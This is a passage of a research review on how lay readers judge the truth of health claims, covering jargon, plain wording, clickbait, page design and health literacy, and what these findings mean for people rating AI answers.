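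Readers thought better of the author's integrity and benevolence when the text avoided jargon. The plainer wording did not make readers overconfident, although earlier work had led the researchers to expect that it would. It also did not make the author seem less expert, as earlier research had suggested it might.

This finding is hard to dismiss because the survey was large. Even if Fick and colleagues had divided their participants equally among three levels of jargon, they would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. They should have detected an effect as large as those in the older experiments.

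Fick and colleagues also used mediation analysis, which estimates whether one measured variable accounts for the link between two others. How easy the text felt accounted for some of the link between jargon and the author's credibility, but readers' judgements of their own understanding did not. This fits the idea that the easiness effect occurs because ease makes a text and its author more attractive, but does not support the idea that ease works by inflating readers' opinion of themselves.

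The survey cannot show that the older results were flukes, because it was a conceptual replication, which tested the same idea with a different text and procedure. The effect might not appear if the most technical version was still fairly readable, or if the plainest one still reminded people that the subject was difficult. Fick and colleagues themselves raise text comprehensibility as an issue. They conclude that suitable avoidance of jargon need not make readers overrate themselves, but this does not rule out cases where it does. They varied the amount of jargon and not the truth of the text, so this is again a result about acceptance.

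### Scientific style without difficult wording

Most of these studies changed ease and scientific style together. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, varied them separately. They preregistered their plan before collecting data, so they could not pick an analysis for its results. Each of 1,467 members of the German public read four short research summaries. Each summary was either easy or hard to read, and either more or less scientific in style. After each one, participants rated how trustworthy they found the text and its author.

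Readers trusted a summary and its author more when the summary was written in a more scientific style. Whether the summary was easy or hard did not affect trust in either, and it did not change the effect of style.

Style had less influence on readers who were more willing to rely on their own judgement of a claim, and on those with a low need for cognitive closure (the wish for a definite answer). Surprisingly, it had more influence on those who believed more strongly in comparing several sources, perhaps because they care about evidence and take a scientific style as a sign of it. Hiring raters who say they believe in cross-checking would not protect a developer against this effect, though people's beliefs about checking do not show how well they do it.

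Earlier research also found a style effect. In 2011, Thomm and Bromme found that laypeople judged texts with references and details about methods to be more credible and more scientific. The evidence on ease of understanding is less consistent. Jonas and Rosman reported in 2024 that it could offset the influence of scientific style on credibility, particularly when the content was not very complex.

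Jonas and colleagues asked readers only about trust, not how far they agreed with a claim, how confident they felt in their own judgement or whether they wanted an expert, so their null result on ease leaves much of the easiness effect untested. According to their conference abstract, *Ideally Easy and Scientific?* (2023), all the summaries came from published psychology articles, so readers never had to tell a sound summary from a false one. Trusting a scientific style may be sensible where most texts written that way are sound, but style is a worse guide where anyone can produce it without having done the science.

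### Technical words in poor explanations

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) comes closest to testing discernment. Its nine preregistered experiments, with 6,698 participants, varied both how good an explanation was and how technical it sounded.

Cruz and Lombrozo wrote three explanations of why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. The circular one only repeats that crushing the candy can result in visible light. In the complete one, crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, the static discharges energy, and something absorbs the energy and gives it off again as visible light. The minimal one falls somewhere between the two. The researchers then either added jargon to each explanation, such as a remark about colliding charged leptons, or replaced plain words with jargon. The table shows how far each change moved the average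 rating, in points on the rating scale.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

The changes of −0.02, −0.08 and −0.10 were not statistically significant. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, although people did not find them any easier to understand. It never improved better explanations, and it made them worse when it replaced plain words.

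In a further experiment, the researchers tested circular and complete explanations together. Added jargon raised satisfaction with the circular ones by 0.80 points but barely changed satisfaction with the complete ones, so the gap between them narrowed. The jargon made readers distinguish less between good and bad explanations, which greater leniency alone would not do.

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a plainly worded circular explanation but assume that an unfamiliar technical term fills it. In one of their examples, people told that scented candles cause bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair mechanisms" suppose that these mechanisms, whatever they are, supply the missing link. Consistent with this, readers rated circular explanations with jargon as having fewer gaps. Made-up terms such as "dryholysis" also made circular explanations more satisfying.

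Jargon had less effect when readers had to answer a question or write an explanation themselves. When participants had to answer a follow-up question that only the complete explanation could answer, jargon's advantage in circular explanations shrank by 0.41 points. In another experiment, participants tried to write their own explanation. Their satisfaction with the original then fell by 0.42 points if it contained jargon and rose by 0.13 if it did not.

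However, how well a text explains something is separate from whether it is true. The circular explanation about candy is true, for example, while a complete explanation can be false at every step. Readers can detect circularity without knowing any chemistry, which is why they noticed it when the jargon was absent. A plausible error, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise complete and orderly answer, leaves no gap for them to notice. The experiments show that technical words can hide a defect lay readers would otherwise see, but not how such words affect defects those readers could not have seen anyway.

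### Whether the two effects can both be right

The findings may be compatible because ease and technical style could affect different judgements. Ease would make readers more confident in themselves, while technical style would make the author seem more authoritative. Several results fit this explanation. In the 2012 and 2017 studies, easy texts made people more willing to do without an expert. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made the source seem more expert, whether the explanation was circular or complete, and in several of their experiments it made readers more willing to defer to experts.

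Other results do not fit this pattern. Fick and colleagues did not find the rise in self-confidence in a large sample. Salzmann and colleagues found that ease raised both confidence and trust in the summary, with a larger effect on trust, while Jonas and colleagues found that ease had no effect on trust. These results suggest no common rule, though Salzmann and colleagues offer a possible reason for their own. Cartoons may make any content look less scientific, so style would then do little to offset the effect of ease.

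In the jargon experiments, people expected others to rate their explanation of a subject more highly after reading a circular explanation with technical terms than after reading a plain circular one. Their confidence fell when they had to write the explanation, and fewer than a quarter of the attempts in the sample Cruz and Lombrozo examined used any jargon. So technical wording can also inflate readers' opinion of how well they can explain a subject, at least when the plain alternative is obviously uninformative.

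A narrower version of the reconciliation holds up better, in which wording may affect different parts of trust differently. Technical terms seem to make authors seem more expert, while plain language made them seem more honest and well-meaning in Fick and colleagues' survey. In an experiment by the researcher David Markowitz, ChatGPT-4 wrote plain summaries of 800 scientific abstracts, and 274 people in the United States rated the authors based on AI-written and human-written summaries. According to PsyPost's *Generative AI simplifies science communication*, the simpler AI summaries also increased trust in scientists.

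A text can also be both easy to read and scientific in style, with short sentences and familiar words alongside references, percentages and a description of how researchers ran the trial. Jonas and colleagues' experiment included summaries like this, and readers trusted them as much as they trusted harder summaries in the same style. Chatbots can write this way on request, so a false medical answer could be easy to follow and still look scientific, although none of these experiments tested one.

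### Whether plain wording reduces checking

The reported drop in how much readers wanted to consult an expert may matter more than the rise in agreement. Looking the claim up was the only check that would expose the false antibiotic sentence, and readers who feel competent have less reason to do it. Plain wording could therefore increase errors even if it didn't affect how well people judge the text itself.

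The reader in the earlier table cannot tell true claims from false ones and accepts 60% of both. Suppose this reader looks up 40 of every 100 claims, always finds the right answer, and judges the rest as before. Of 100 true claims, they accept the 40 they looked up and 36 of the other 60, for a total of 76. Of 100 false claims, they reject the 40 they looked up and accept 36 of the other 60. Discernment, the difference between 76 and 36, is 40 points, all from looking claims up. If easy wording leads the same reader to look up only 20 claims in 100, they accept 68 true claims and 48 false ones, and discernment falls to 20 points.

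The evidence that readers actually check less after reading plain wording is weak. The 2012 and 2017 studies recorded what people said they wanted, and Fick and colleagues asked a similar question and did not find this harm. Participants in the video experiment rated themselves about equally likely to look for more information after a plain summary (4.18 out of 7) and after an abstract (4.02). In 2021, Kerwer and colleagues found that plain language summaries made readers more interested in seeing the full paper. Those readers also understood the research more accurately. Developers would lose that benefit if they made answers harder to read to prevent overconfidence.

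For AI developers, the results do not show that raters will consistently favour either plain or technical answers. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that language models may learn to include jargon because people respond to it. If that happens, their results suggest it would do most harm in answers that explain little, because technical terms made only those answers more satisfying.

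## Editorial style, testimonials and page design in false health messages

Besides the vocabulary of a health message, readers see its headline, its spelling, any bold type, the names of experts and the page around the text. Slovak teenagers in focus groups had said that superlatives, clickbait headlines, grammar mistakes, appeals to authority and bold type all made a message less believable. Greškovičová, Masaryk and colleagues (2022), in *Superlatives, clickbaits, appeals to authority, poor grammar, or boldface*, tested whether these features actually lower trust.

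### Five edits to messages about fruit and vegetables

The researchers wrote six true messages of up to 35 words, each about a health benefit of a fruit or vegetable. One explained that carrots contain pectin, which helps to lower cholesterol. They chose messages that readers in a pilot study had trusted about equally. They then made five altered versions of each, adding either three superlatives, a clickbait title, three small grammar mistakes, an invented source or bold type on some words.

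A seventh message falsely claimed that beans contain "iqmerctin", a substance that increases intelligence. The researchers made up the name from "IQ" and ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some people had promoted as a COVID-19 cure.

Each of 300 students aged 16 to 19 read the false message, one unaltered true message and one true message with each kind of edit. They rated how much they believed each message from 1 to 5.

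| Message | Average trust | Difference from unaltered true message |
|---|---|---|
| True, with an invented source | 3.60 | +0.08 |
| True, unaltered | 3.52 | – |
| True, with grammar mistakes | 3.45 | −0.07 |
| True, with bold type | 3.45 | −0.07 |
| True, with superlatives | 3.42 | −0.10 |
| True, with a clickbait title | 3.26 | −0.26 |
| False | 2.79 | −0.73 |

Clickbait was the only edit that significantly lowered trust in true messages. Judging by the published test results, a difference had to reach about 0.15 points to be significant, so the other edits may have had smaller effects that went undetected. Teenagers in the focus groups had named all five edits as warning signs, but the other four made little or no difference here.

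On average, students trusted the false message less than the true ones. However, only 48.3% trusted the unaltered true message more than the false one, while 40.7% rated the two the same and 11% trusted the false one more. Some of the ties may be weak evidence about students' ability to tell the messages apart, because a five-point scale is coarse and a student with mild doubts about both could have ticked 3 twice. It would help to know how often students gave two true messages the same rating.

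The experiment's main weakness is that all its evidence about falsehood comes from one message, which claimed that beans raise intelligence. That claim is surprising enough that students could doubt it from general knowledge. They would probably have found it harder to catch a message that attributed the carrots' effect on cholesterol to iron instead of pectin.

The researchers also edited only true messages, so their results show how clickbait affects the acceptance of true messages but not how it affects readers' ability to tell true messages from false ones.

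Students with higher scores for scientific reasoning and analytical thinking showed a slightly larger gap in trust between the true and the false message (correlations of 0.17 and 0.12). Those tests had only six and four questions, and their reliability was low (0.44 and 0.38, when researchers usually want at least 0.7). Low reliability makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The standard correction, dividing by the square root of the reliability, raises the correlations to 0.26 and 0.19, which are still modest. It does not account for noise in the trust gap itself, which came from just two ratings. Media literacy had no significant link with the gap. That scale was reliable (0.85), but it measured how often students said they think critically about media, not how well they do it.

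### What lay readers and experts notice on a page

The Slovak students saw bare text, without a logo, a website or a link. People seem to pay a great deal of attention to such things on real pages. For *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002) had 2,684 people each compare two live websites on the same topic, pick the more credible one and, if they wished, explain why. Visual design, including layout, typography, images and colours, came up in 46.1% of the 2,440 comments, more than any other subject. The tone of the writing came up in 9.0%, usually because slang or sensationalism had put someone off.

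In a poll earlier that year, 1,500 American internet users were asked about their habits in general terms. Respondents called features such as a privacy policy vital to a site's credibility, but fewer than 1% of the comments on actual sites mentioned a privacy policy.

For the companion study *Experts vs. Online Consumers*, Stanford, Tauber and colleagues (2002) asked eight health experts to judge the same ten health sites. The table shows how often each group's comments on those sites mentioned each subject. One comment could cover several subjects.

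| Subject of comment | Lay readers | Health experts |
|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 41.8% | 7.6% |
| Scope and focus of the information | 33.0% | 19.7% |
| Advertising | 21.3% | 13.6% |
| Name, reputation or affiliation | 16.5% | 43.9% |
| Writing tone | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| Sources cited | 6.5% | 25.8% |

Lay readers wrote mostly about how a site looked and how much it covered, while experts wrote mostly about who ran it and where its information came from. One lay reader found InteliHealth, a site affiliated with Harvard Medical School, more believable than the Mayo Clinic's site and could only suggest the colours or page layout as the reason.

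However, only 1.5% of the experts' comments dealt with the accuracy of the information apart from its sources, compared with 14.3% of lay comments across all the sites in the larger study. One expert wrote that there was no need to look at the website of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, to trust it. The experts' advantage here seems to have been knowing which institutions deserve trust, which is a different skill from spotting false statements.

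The two groups also ranked the ten sites in a similar order, though for different reasons. The rank correlation was about 0.86, where 1 would mean identical orders, and both groups put the same four sites at the bottom. Among the top sites, they disagreed most clearly about the National Institutes of Health, which every expert ranked first and lay readers ranked third.

Perhaps respected institutions could afford good designers, so their sites looked professional. Lay readers may also have recognised the Mayo Clinic's name without mentioning it. Either way, when they chose between whole sites, judging by appearance led them to choices close to the experts'. Neither group had to find a false statement on a page, a task in which good design would not help.

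The comparison of comments is rough. The experts' percentages are consistent with a total of only 66 comments, which would make 7.6% just five comments. The experts also gave their names and knew that a consumer organisation was behind the study, which may have encouraged them to offer weightier reasons. The lay participants were earning a $5 donation for a charity and had little reason to study the sites closely. Fogg and colleagues expected design to matter less, though still to matter, to someone looking up a sick relative's illness, and they noted that their design category was very broad. In both studies, the reasons people wrote down may differ from what actually swayed them.

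Watching people search avoids some of that problem. Eysenbach and Köhler (2002), in *How do consumers search for and appraise health information*, first held focus groups with 21 internet users in Heidelberg, Germany. Participants said they looked mainly at a site's source, then at signs such as professional design and a scientific or official touch. Some wanted a photograph of the site's owner and trusted the content more if the owner looked trustworthy.

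The researchers then watched 17 people, six of them from the focus groups, look up answers to health questions. Nobody opened an "about us" page or read a disclaimer. Afterwards, 12 of them could name the website or the organisation behind it for only 18 of 86 answers, even though the sites had disclosed this information. In six cases, people looking up abortion law landed on Austrian or Swiss sites, whose information did not necessarily apply in Germany, and half of them did not notice.

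This inattention seems to have done little harm. Participants found a page with an answer to 129 of 136 questions, in under six minutes on average. The researchers did not grade the answers formally, but they came across no gross misinformation and thought wrong answers were more likely to come from misunderstanding a page. People who ignore the source can still find good answers as long as the search results are sound. The sample was small, though, and since nothing depended on the answers, participants may have taken less care than patients would.

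### Testimonials and borrowed authority

Readers in a more recent study also mentioned the source, and features that mislead them. For *How the General Public Navigates Health Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), Sathianathan, Mhd Ali and Chong interviewed 22 Malaysian adults, aged 19 to 54, with varied jobs and education. Interviewees said they grew suspicious when a product supposedly cured everything, when the remedy seemed too simple for a serious illness, or when the Ministry of Health had not backed the claim. One distrusted unattractive messages, reasoning that officials would put thought into the graphics. WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label was another warning sign.

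They found false messages harder to identify when the posts were long, had gone viral, contained testimonials or featured endorsements from doctors or academics. Some people took going viral as a sign that a post was reliable, while others took it as a sign of rumour.

Testimonials can mislead even when they are honest. Someone with a cold takes leftover antibiotics, feels better within a week and tells friends that the tablets worked, but the cold would have cleared up anyway. A reader who trusts the storyteller has no reason to doubt the story. A hundred similar stories would add no evidence that the tablets work, because none of them shows how the same cold would have gone without them. Readers have to notice that missing comparison themselves, whereas medical trials include a comparison group to provide it.

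Endorsements by doctors are harder to dismiss, because trusting a doctor on medicine is usually sensible. But the endorsement may be invented, or the doctor may be wrong. One interviewee was frightened by videos in which health workers claimed that vaccination could weaken the immune system. She reasoned that if health workers could be uncertain, people without medical training had little chance of being sure.

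In the Slovak experiment, by contrast, an invented source raised trust by only 0.08 points, which was not significant. Both findings can hold, because the Slovak researchers added a line of text to short true messages that students already found fairly believable, while the Malaysians described doctors who promoted treatments in posts and videos. Sathianathan and colleagues cite earlier research in which a link or named source made false messages seem more credible. But their interviews did not test whether an endorsement changes belief, and the Slovak experiment did not test this for false claims.

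Interviews of this kind also miss the falsehoods that people still believe. Someone who thinks that antibiotics cure colds will not mention the message that taught them so. The resulting list of warning signs therefore probably leaves out whatever the most successful false messages have in common.

### Whether false health text looks different

A reader who watches for clickbait or poor layout assumes that these are more common in false messages than in true ones. Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2025), in *Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content*, compared three collections of short texts, one made up entirely of COVID-19 claims that fact-checkers had found false.

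| Collection | Number of texts | Reading Ease (higher is easier) | Grade level (higher is harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False COVID-19 claims | 7,588 | 11.05 | 15.52 |
| General COVID-19 posts | 10,700 | 43.88 | 11.12 |
| Monkeypox posts | 5,787 | 55.73 | 8.90 |

The false claims had much poorer readability scores. They also contained the fewest exclamation marks and about two and a half times as many words such as "panic" and "crisis". The researchers suggest that false claims imitate the sober style of experts while stirring up fear. If so, readers who favour easy text would be somewhat less likely to believe them, and readers who trust a scientific style would be more likely to.

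But the comparison cannot show that false health text generally reads this way. The general COVID-19 collection comes from a fake-news detection competition and contains both true and false posts. The monkeypox posts come from a Twitter dataset on monkeypox misinformation, so neither collection can represent true text. The false claims came from fact-checkers' archives, while the other collections came mainly from social media. Some of the quoted examples, such as one that begins "This video shows workmen", look like a fact-checker's summary of a rumour, so the sober punctuation may be the fact-checkers' own.

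As with the antibiotic sentences, the readability scores are also doubtful for texts this short. One popular false claim, "Taking chlorine dioxide helps fight coronavirus", recommends swallowing a bleach. Its six words have 14 syllables, which gives it a Reading Ease of about 3. That rates it as harder than most academic prose, though almost anyone can follow it. Replacing "coronavirus" with "colds" removes four syllables and raises the score to about 60, Flesch's floor for plain English. The name of the disease cannot explain the whole gap, since the general posts were also about COVID-19, but a low score may be a poor guide to the style of a single post.

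Sikosana and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the collections could explain some of their results. They also cite earlier findings that some health misinformation uses simplified language. Computer classifiers can often separate false posts from true ones within a particular collection. But unlike a reader with one message, they learn from thousands of labelled examples and can use the topic as well as the style.

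Walji, Sagaram and colleagues (2004), in *Efficacy of Quality Criteria to Identify Potentially Harmful Information*, more directly tested the signs of quality that web users have long been told to check. They searched for three popular herbal remedies, ginseng, ginkgo and St John's wort, on ten search engines and recorded whether each of the 150 sites they found met 15 criteria, such as naming an author, giving references, showing a date and describing an editorial review. Clinically trained reviewers, who could not see the sites' names or logos, then looked for statements that might injure someone who acted on them, such as advice to take too high a dose.

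The researchers found harmful statements on 38 sites, or 25%. None of the 15 criteria reliably separated these sites from the rest. References appeared on 37% of the harmful sites and 36% of the others, and a named author appeared on 29% and 27%, respectively. Harmful sites were somewhat more likely to make their sources clear and to mention an editorial review, but the researchers ran 44 statistical tests, and about two results that strong would be expected by chance.

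Sites with references were harmful about as often (14 of 54, or 26%) as sites without them (24 of 96, or 25%), so references were no guide to safety. They may still be useful elsewhere. The same research group had earlier found some evidence that breast cancer sites meeting more of the criteria were less likely to contain false statements. Conventional medicine has a large research literature to cite, whereas the evidence on herbal remedies was thin. Whether a sign is informative depends on the collection of texts, and readers seldom know which kind of collection a page belongs to.

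### What editing removes

A surface feature, such as ease of reading, can help a reader only if true and false texts differ in it. Suppose that 10 of 100 true messages and 40 of 100 false ones have clickbait titles, and that a reader who knows nothing about medicine rejects every message with such a title. The reader then accepts 90 true messages and 60 false ones, for a discernment of 30 percentage points.

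If the people behind the false messages rewrite all 40 of their clickbait titles, the same reader, who is just as careful as before, accepts every false message but still rejects 10 true ones, so discernment falls to −10 points.

An editor can easily rewrite a title, correct the grammar or add a list of references without changing the claim. Tidying the message about beans could make it match the one about carrots in every visible respect, but iqmerctin would still not exist. Sikosana and colleagues propose that automatic systems could flag unusually complex posts, but such a filter would miss a plainly worded falsehood and might flag a genuine summary of a journal article.

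Readers who distrust miracle cures and sensational headlines will avoid some carelessly written falsehoods. A language model's answers are usually already polished, so grammar and layout give a non-expert rater little help in comparing two of them. When both answers come from the same model, the rater also cannot choose between them by asking who runs the site, as health experts tend to do.

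## How much health literacy helps readers spot false health claims

When raters can't tell from how an answer looks whether it is true, they have to rely on their own ability to appraise its claims. Health literacy seems the obvious skill to look for, but the usual measures of it mostly leave out that ability.

### Tests and self-ratings

Some measures of health literacy are tests. In the Newest Vital Sign, people read the nutrition label from a tub of ice cream, then work out how many calories the whole tub contains and whether someone with a peanut allergy could safely eat it. In other tests, they choose which of three words goes best with a medical term, or say how often a die should land on an even number in 1,000 rolls.

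Other measures ask people to rate themselves. The European Health Literacy Survey Questionnaire lists 47 tasks, such as judging when to get a second opinion from another doctor, and people score each from 1 (very difficult) to 4 (very easy). Rolova, Gavurova and Petruzelka (2020), in *Exploring Health Literacy in Individuals with Alcohol Addiction*, give the formula that turns the average answer into a score from 0 to 50:

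Score = (average answer − 1) × 50 ÷ 3

Someone who gives every task a 3 scores 33.3, just inside the range that counts as sufficient.

Neither the ice cream test nor the questionnaire shows whether someone can appraise a claim. People taking the ice cream test are meant to treat the label as correct, so they can get full marks without doubting anything they read. The questionnaire covers appraisal but records only how easy people find it, and someone who believes everything they read may find it very easy.

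Tests and self-ratings also agree poorly. In *Examining the Factor Structure of Objective Health Literacy and Numeracy Scales*, Moriishi, Takano and colleagues (2026) gave five tests and the questionnaire to 16,097 adults in Japan. Correlations between test results and self-rated health literacy ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, so self-ratings accounted for only 2% to 20% of the differences in test results. They also cite an experiment in which high test scores, but not high self-ratings, were associated with the ability to evaluate health websites critically.

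Self-ratings of online health skills do no better. *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation* (Alabri, 2026), a narrative review, cites one study in which people who rated these skills highly held no fewer misperceptions after seeing misinformation. In another study, people with high self-ratings were worse at telling AI-written health misinformation from human-written misinformation, though this tested whether they could recognise the author, not whether they could recognise a falsehood. A developer who wants health-literate raters should therefore test their skills instead of relying on self-ratings.

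### What cursor movements showed

Two experiments measured how people with higher and lower test scores judge true and false claims. *Making decisions about health information on social media* (Lowry, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used 60 short true statements about vaccines, alcohol and smoking, based on information from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Each had an unsupported counterpart that differed by only a word or phrase. Each participant saw one statement from every pair, 30 true and 30 false, so the writing style gave almost no clue to which were false.

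In the first experiment, 146 American adults judged the statements on their own. In the second, 162 others judged the same statements shown as tweets, with a profile picture and a number of likes. Everyone answered four of the ice cream questions. Three or more correct answers counted as adequate health literacy, and roughly a third of each group scored lower.

Participants had 2.5 seconds to read a statement. They then had eight seconds to move the cursor from the bottom centre of the screen to a "True" or "False" button in one of the top corners. Someone who is unsure may drift towards one button and turn back, so the researchers counted these sideways reversals as a sign of uncertainty.

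| | Statements, adequate literacy | Statements, inadequate literacy | Tweets, adequate literacy | Tweets, inadequate literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| Discernment | 68 points | 60 points | 76 points | 58 points |
| Average reversals | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Average time to answer | 2.7 s | 3.1 s | 2.8 s | 3.2 s |

The discernment figures follow from the accuracy figures. When half the statements are true, discernment equals twice the percentage of correct answers minus 100.

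People with adequate health literacy scores were better at telling true from false in both experiments. The researchers' statistical model estimated that they were 3.1 percentage points more accurate on statements (95% interval 0.6 to 5.8) and 7.7 points more accurate on tweets (5.1 to 10.1). Their d′, a measure of how well someone distinguishes true from false, was 1.20, against 0.95 for the others. Both values are oddly low, since a reader who gets 84% right with no bias towards answering "true" or "false" should have a d′ of about 2.0. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size.

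Adequate scorers were also more willing to click "True", so they were more trusting as well as more discerning. If health literacy simply made people suspicious, one would expect them to be less trusting. Lowry and colleagues suggest that low scorers may distrust public health bodies, the source of the true statements. The researchers had not planned this analysis or the one using d′ in advance, so both need repeating.

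The results on confidence are harder to interpret. On bare statements, low scorers reversed direction more often than high scorers, as would be expected if they sensed they were less accurate. On tweets, the two groups reversed equally often, although low scorers made almost twice as many mistakes (21% against 12%). Lowry and colleagues conclude that the tweet format made low scorers overconfident, perhaps because they used the picture and the likes as clues.

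But nobody asked participants how sure they were, and different people took part in the two experiments. Another result fits poorly with overconfidence. Low scorers changed course abruptly near the end of 30.3% of their trials, compared with 26.7% for high scorers, so they seem to have second-guessed themselves slightly more. The researchers had expected the reverse because they thought people with low literacy go with their first impression.

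Sums about ice cream predict whether people know the effects of alcohol, most likely because people who do well on the test also tend to read better, know more or have had more schooling. Lowry and colleagues mention reading ability and working memory. Their experiments show that high scorers are better at telling true claims from false ones, but not that teaching someone to read labels would help.

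### More discerning or just more sceptical

Reviews consistently find that people with more health literacy believe fewer falsehoods. Nan, Wang and Thier's systematic review, *Why do people believe health misinformation and who is at risk* (2022), found that older and better-educated people were less susceptible. ScienceUpFirst's summary of that review, *Why is misinformation believable and who's at risk* (2022), adds subject knowledge, literacy, numeracy and trust in science as protective factors. Alabri also links lower health literacy to more belief in false claims across many topics and populations.

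Much of this evidence cannot separate discernment from scepticism because, according to Alabri, studies most often ask people to rate the accuracy of a set of false claims. Alabri's review also doesn't combine its studies into an average effect, so the best indication of the effect's size comes from the mouse-tracking experiments, where the gaps in discernment were 8 points for statements and 18 for tweets.

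The benefit also depends on the kind of falsehood. In a survey of 1,488 Japanese adults that Alabri describes, people with higher health literacy believed less misinformation about COVID-19 and vaccination, but literacy had no direct effect on belief in conspiracy theories. In another survey, of 693 Chinese adults, people with higher media literacy judged the credibility of health information better but continued to rely more on a false claim after reading a valid correction. That would matter to a developer who corrects raters' mistakes and expects the raters to stop relying on the false claims.

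Related research on thinking style points towards discernment. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, asked 634 people at Chilean universities to judge 16 true and 16 false headlines about COVID-19. They calculated d′ and a second number, c, which measures how readily someone answers "true" whatever the statement:

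c = −(z(true acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)) ÷ 2

Here z is the same normal-curve conversion as in d′. If c is zero, the reader leans neither way, and if it is negative, the reader leans towards answering "true". The cautious reader in the earlier table, who accepts 70% of true statements and 30% of false ones, has a c of 0, and the lenient reader has a c of −0.46.

People who were better at resisting a tempting wrong answer on reasoning puzzles had a higher d′ (they were better at telling true headlines from false ones), and people who believed in pseudoscience had a lower one. Both traits were only weakly linked to c, the general tendency to accept or reject headlines. People did not accept more false headlines when they had to remember a five-digit number while judging them, which suggests that the mistakes did not come mainly from a lack of spare attention. However, Puebla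 and colleagues did not measure health literacy. The earlier experiment with Slovak students did not separate d′ from c, and it found that the gap in trust was only weakly related to scientific reasoning and unrelated to media literacy.

People who are taught to be critical may judge health claims differently from people who already were. Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2025), in *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, cite their own 2024 trial, in which a lesson in health media literacy made American adults more sceptical of both inaccurate and accurate cancer news. If doubt rose equally for both, the lesson did not make them better at telling one from the other.

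### Whether health-literate readers open the sources

Health literacy could also help indirectly, by leading people to look a claim up. People with higher health literacy report more checking, but the link is weak. In *Associations between health literacy and information-evaluation and decision-making skills in Japanese adults*, health literacy correlated at 0.24 with how often people said they check the source of information, and at 0.22 with how often they said they check the provider's qualifications. Only 37% said they always or often check the source.

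Fewer people open sources when someone is recording their clicks. In a Delft University of Technology study, *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026), 57 people in the European Union and the UK read a scripted conversation with an AI search assistant about coffee and heart health. The assistant gave three answers, and the researchers had planted a factual error in one of them. Each answer linked to a mocked-up journal article and a popular web page, both accurate. Half the conversations used a scientific style, with statistics and technical terms, and half used a friendly one, with jokes and emojis. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each correct answer.

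Thirty-eight of the 57 participants opened no links. Among the rest, the effect of health literacy seemed to depend on the assistant's style. People with low self-rated literacy opened fewer links than people with high self-rated literacy when the assistant was friendly, but more when it was scientific. Degachi and colleagues suggest that technical wording confused less literate readers enough that they looked further, and some participants complained that the scientific version was hard to follow. More literate readers may have taken the same wording as a sign of authority.

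The evidence for this pattern is weak. The study split 57 people into six groups, an average of fewer than ten per group, and four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each while the median person loaded none. The researchers analysed these counts with Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance is about equal to the average after accounting for the other factors in the model. The raw variance was about 16 times the average. One of the fitted coefficients, taken alone, would multiply the number of page visits by more than 10³⁵, a sign that the model had too many terms for so few people. Participants also rated their own literacy, so the groups may have differed more in confidence than in skill.

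Neither literacy nor the assistant's style had a significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly. Each person answered only three questions, so the study could have missed a real benefit of checking. Participants' explanations show that reading an accurate answer does not always prevent mistakes. One person read in the assistant's answer that headache and fatigue were symptoms, reasoned that these could cause dizziness, and wrongly marked a statement about dizziness as true.

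### Reading, appraising and knowing

"Health literacy" covers at least three different things that could help a reader catch an error, and each suits a different kind of error.

- **General reading and number skills** catch contradictions. If a leaflet says to take two tablets every four hours and no more than eight a day, a careful reader can work out that two tablets every four hours makes twelve.
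- **Skill in appraising evidence** catches bad arguments, such as treating recovery from a cold as proof that a remedy worked.
- **Knowledge of the particular disease or drug** catches false statements that contain neither a contradiction nor an argument, such as "antibiotics kill viruses".

Skill in reading and appraising health information helps readers catch a plausible error only if it prompts them to look the claim up, which the Delft participants seldom did. Readers who already know the relevant facts can recognise the error directly, although repetition can make even a claim they know to be false somewhat more believable.

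Confirming this would take an unusual study, in which the same people take separate tests of all three skills and then judge true and false medical claims that contain no other flaws. The nearest comparison is *Factors associated with COVID-19 misinformation rebuttal among college students*, a survey in China. Basic health reading skills, numeracy and a tendency to think reflectively all predicted which students were susceptible to misinformation. Under a stricter cut-off, reading skills and numeracy still predicted this, but reflective thinking did not. The survey's reported predictors do not include knowledge about the virus, so they cannot show whether knowledge would have mattered more.

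The three are hard to separate because they tend to go together. In Moriishi and colleagues' data, test questions fell into three groups: medical vocabulary, numeracy, and a mixture the researchers call synthesis, which means reading health information and judging it using prior knowledge. Scores on the three groups correlated between 0.53 and 0.64. Questions about diabetes or cancer did not form separate groups, though many of them were arithmetic or reading tasks in a medical context that required little knowledge of the disease.

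McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) measured subject knowledge more directly in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*. They gave 537 British adults 30 true-or-false statements about viruses, vaccines and probability, including one that antibiotics can kill viruses. Participants also rated statements about the pandemic, some of them false, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines can alter a person's DNA. People who knew less tended to be more sceptical of the official account, but scepticism and knowledge shared only about 12% of their variation.

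The link is modest, partly because the researchers took care not to measure the same thing twice. They criticise an earlier study which found that opponents of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine knew less about autism. Its knowledge test included a question about the discredited claim that the vaccine is linked to autism, which almost guaranteed that result. The weaker link the researchers found is the relevant one for a developer, because no hiring test can include every fact that a rater will need. The developer has to hope that raters who know some facts about viruses also know others.

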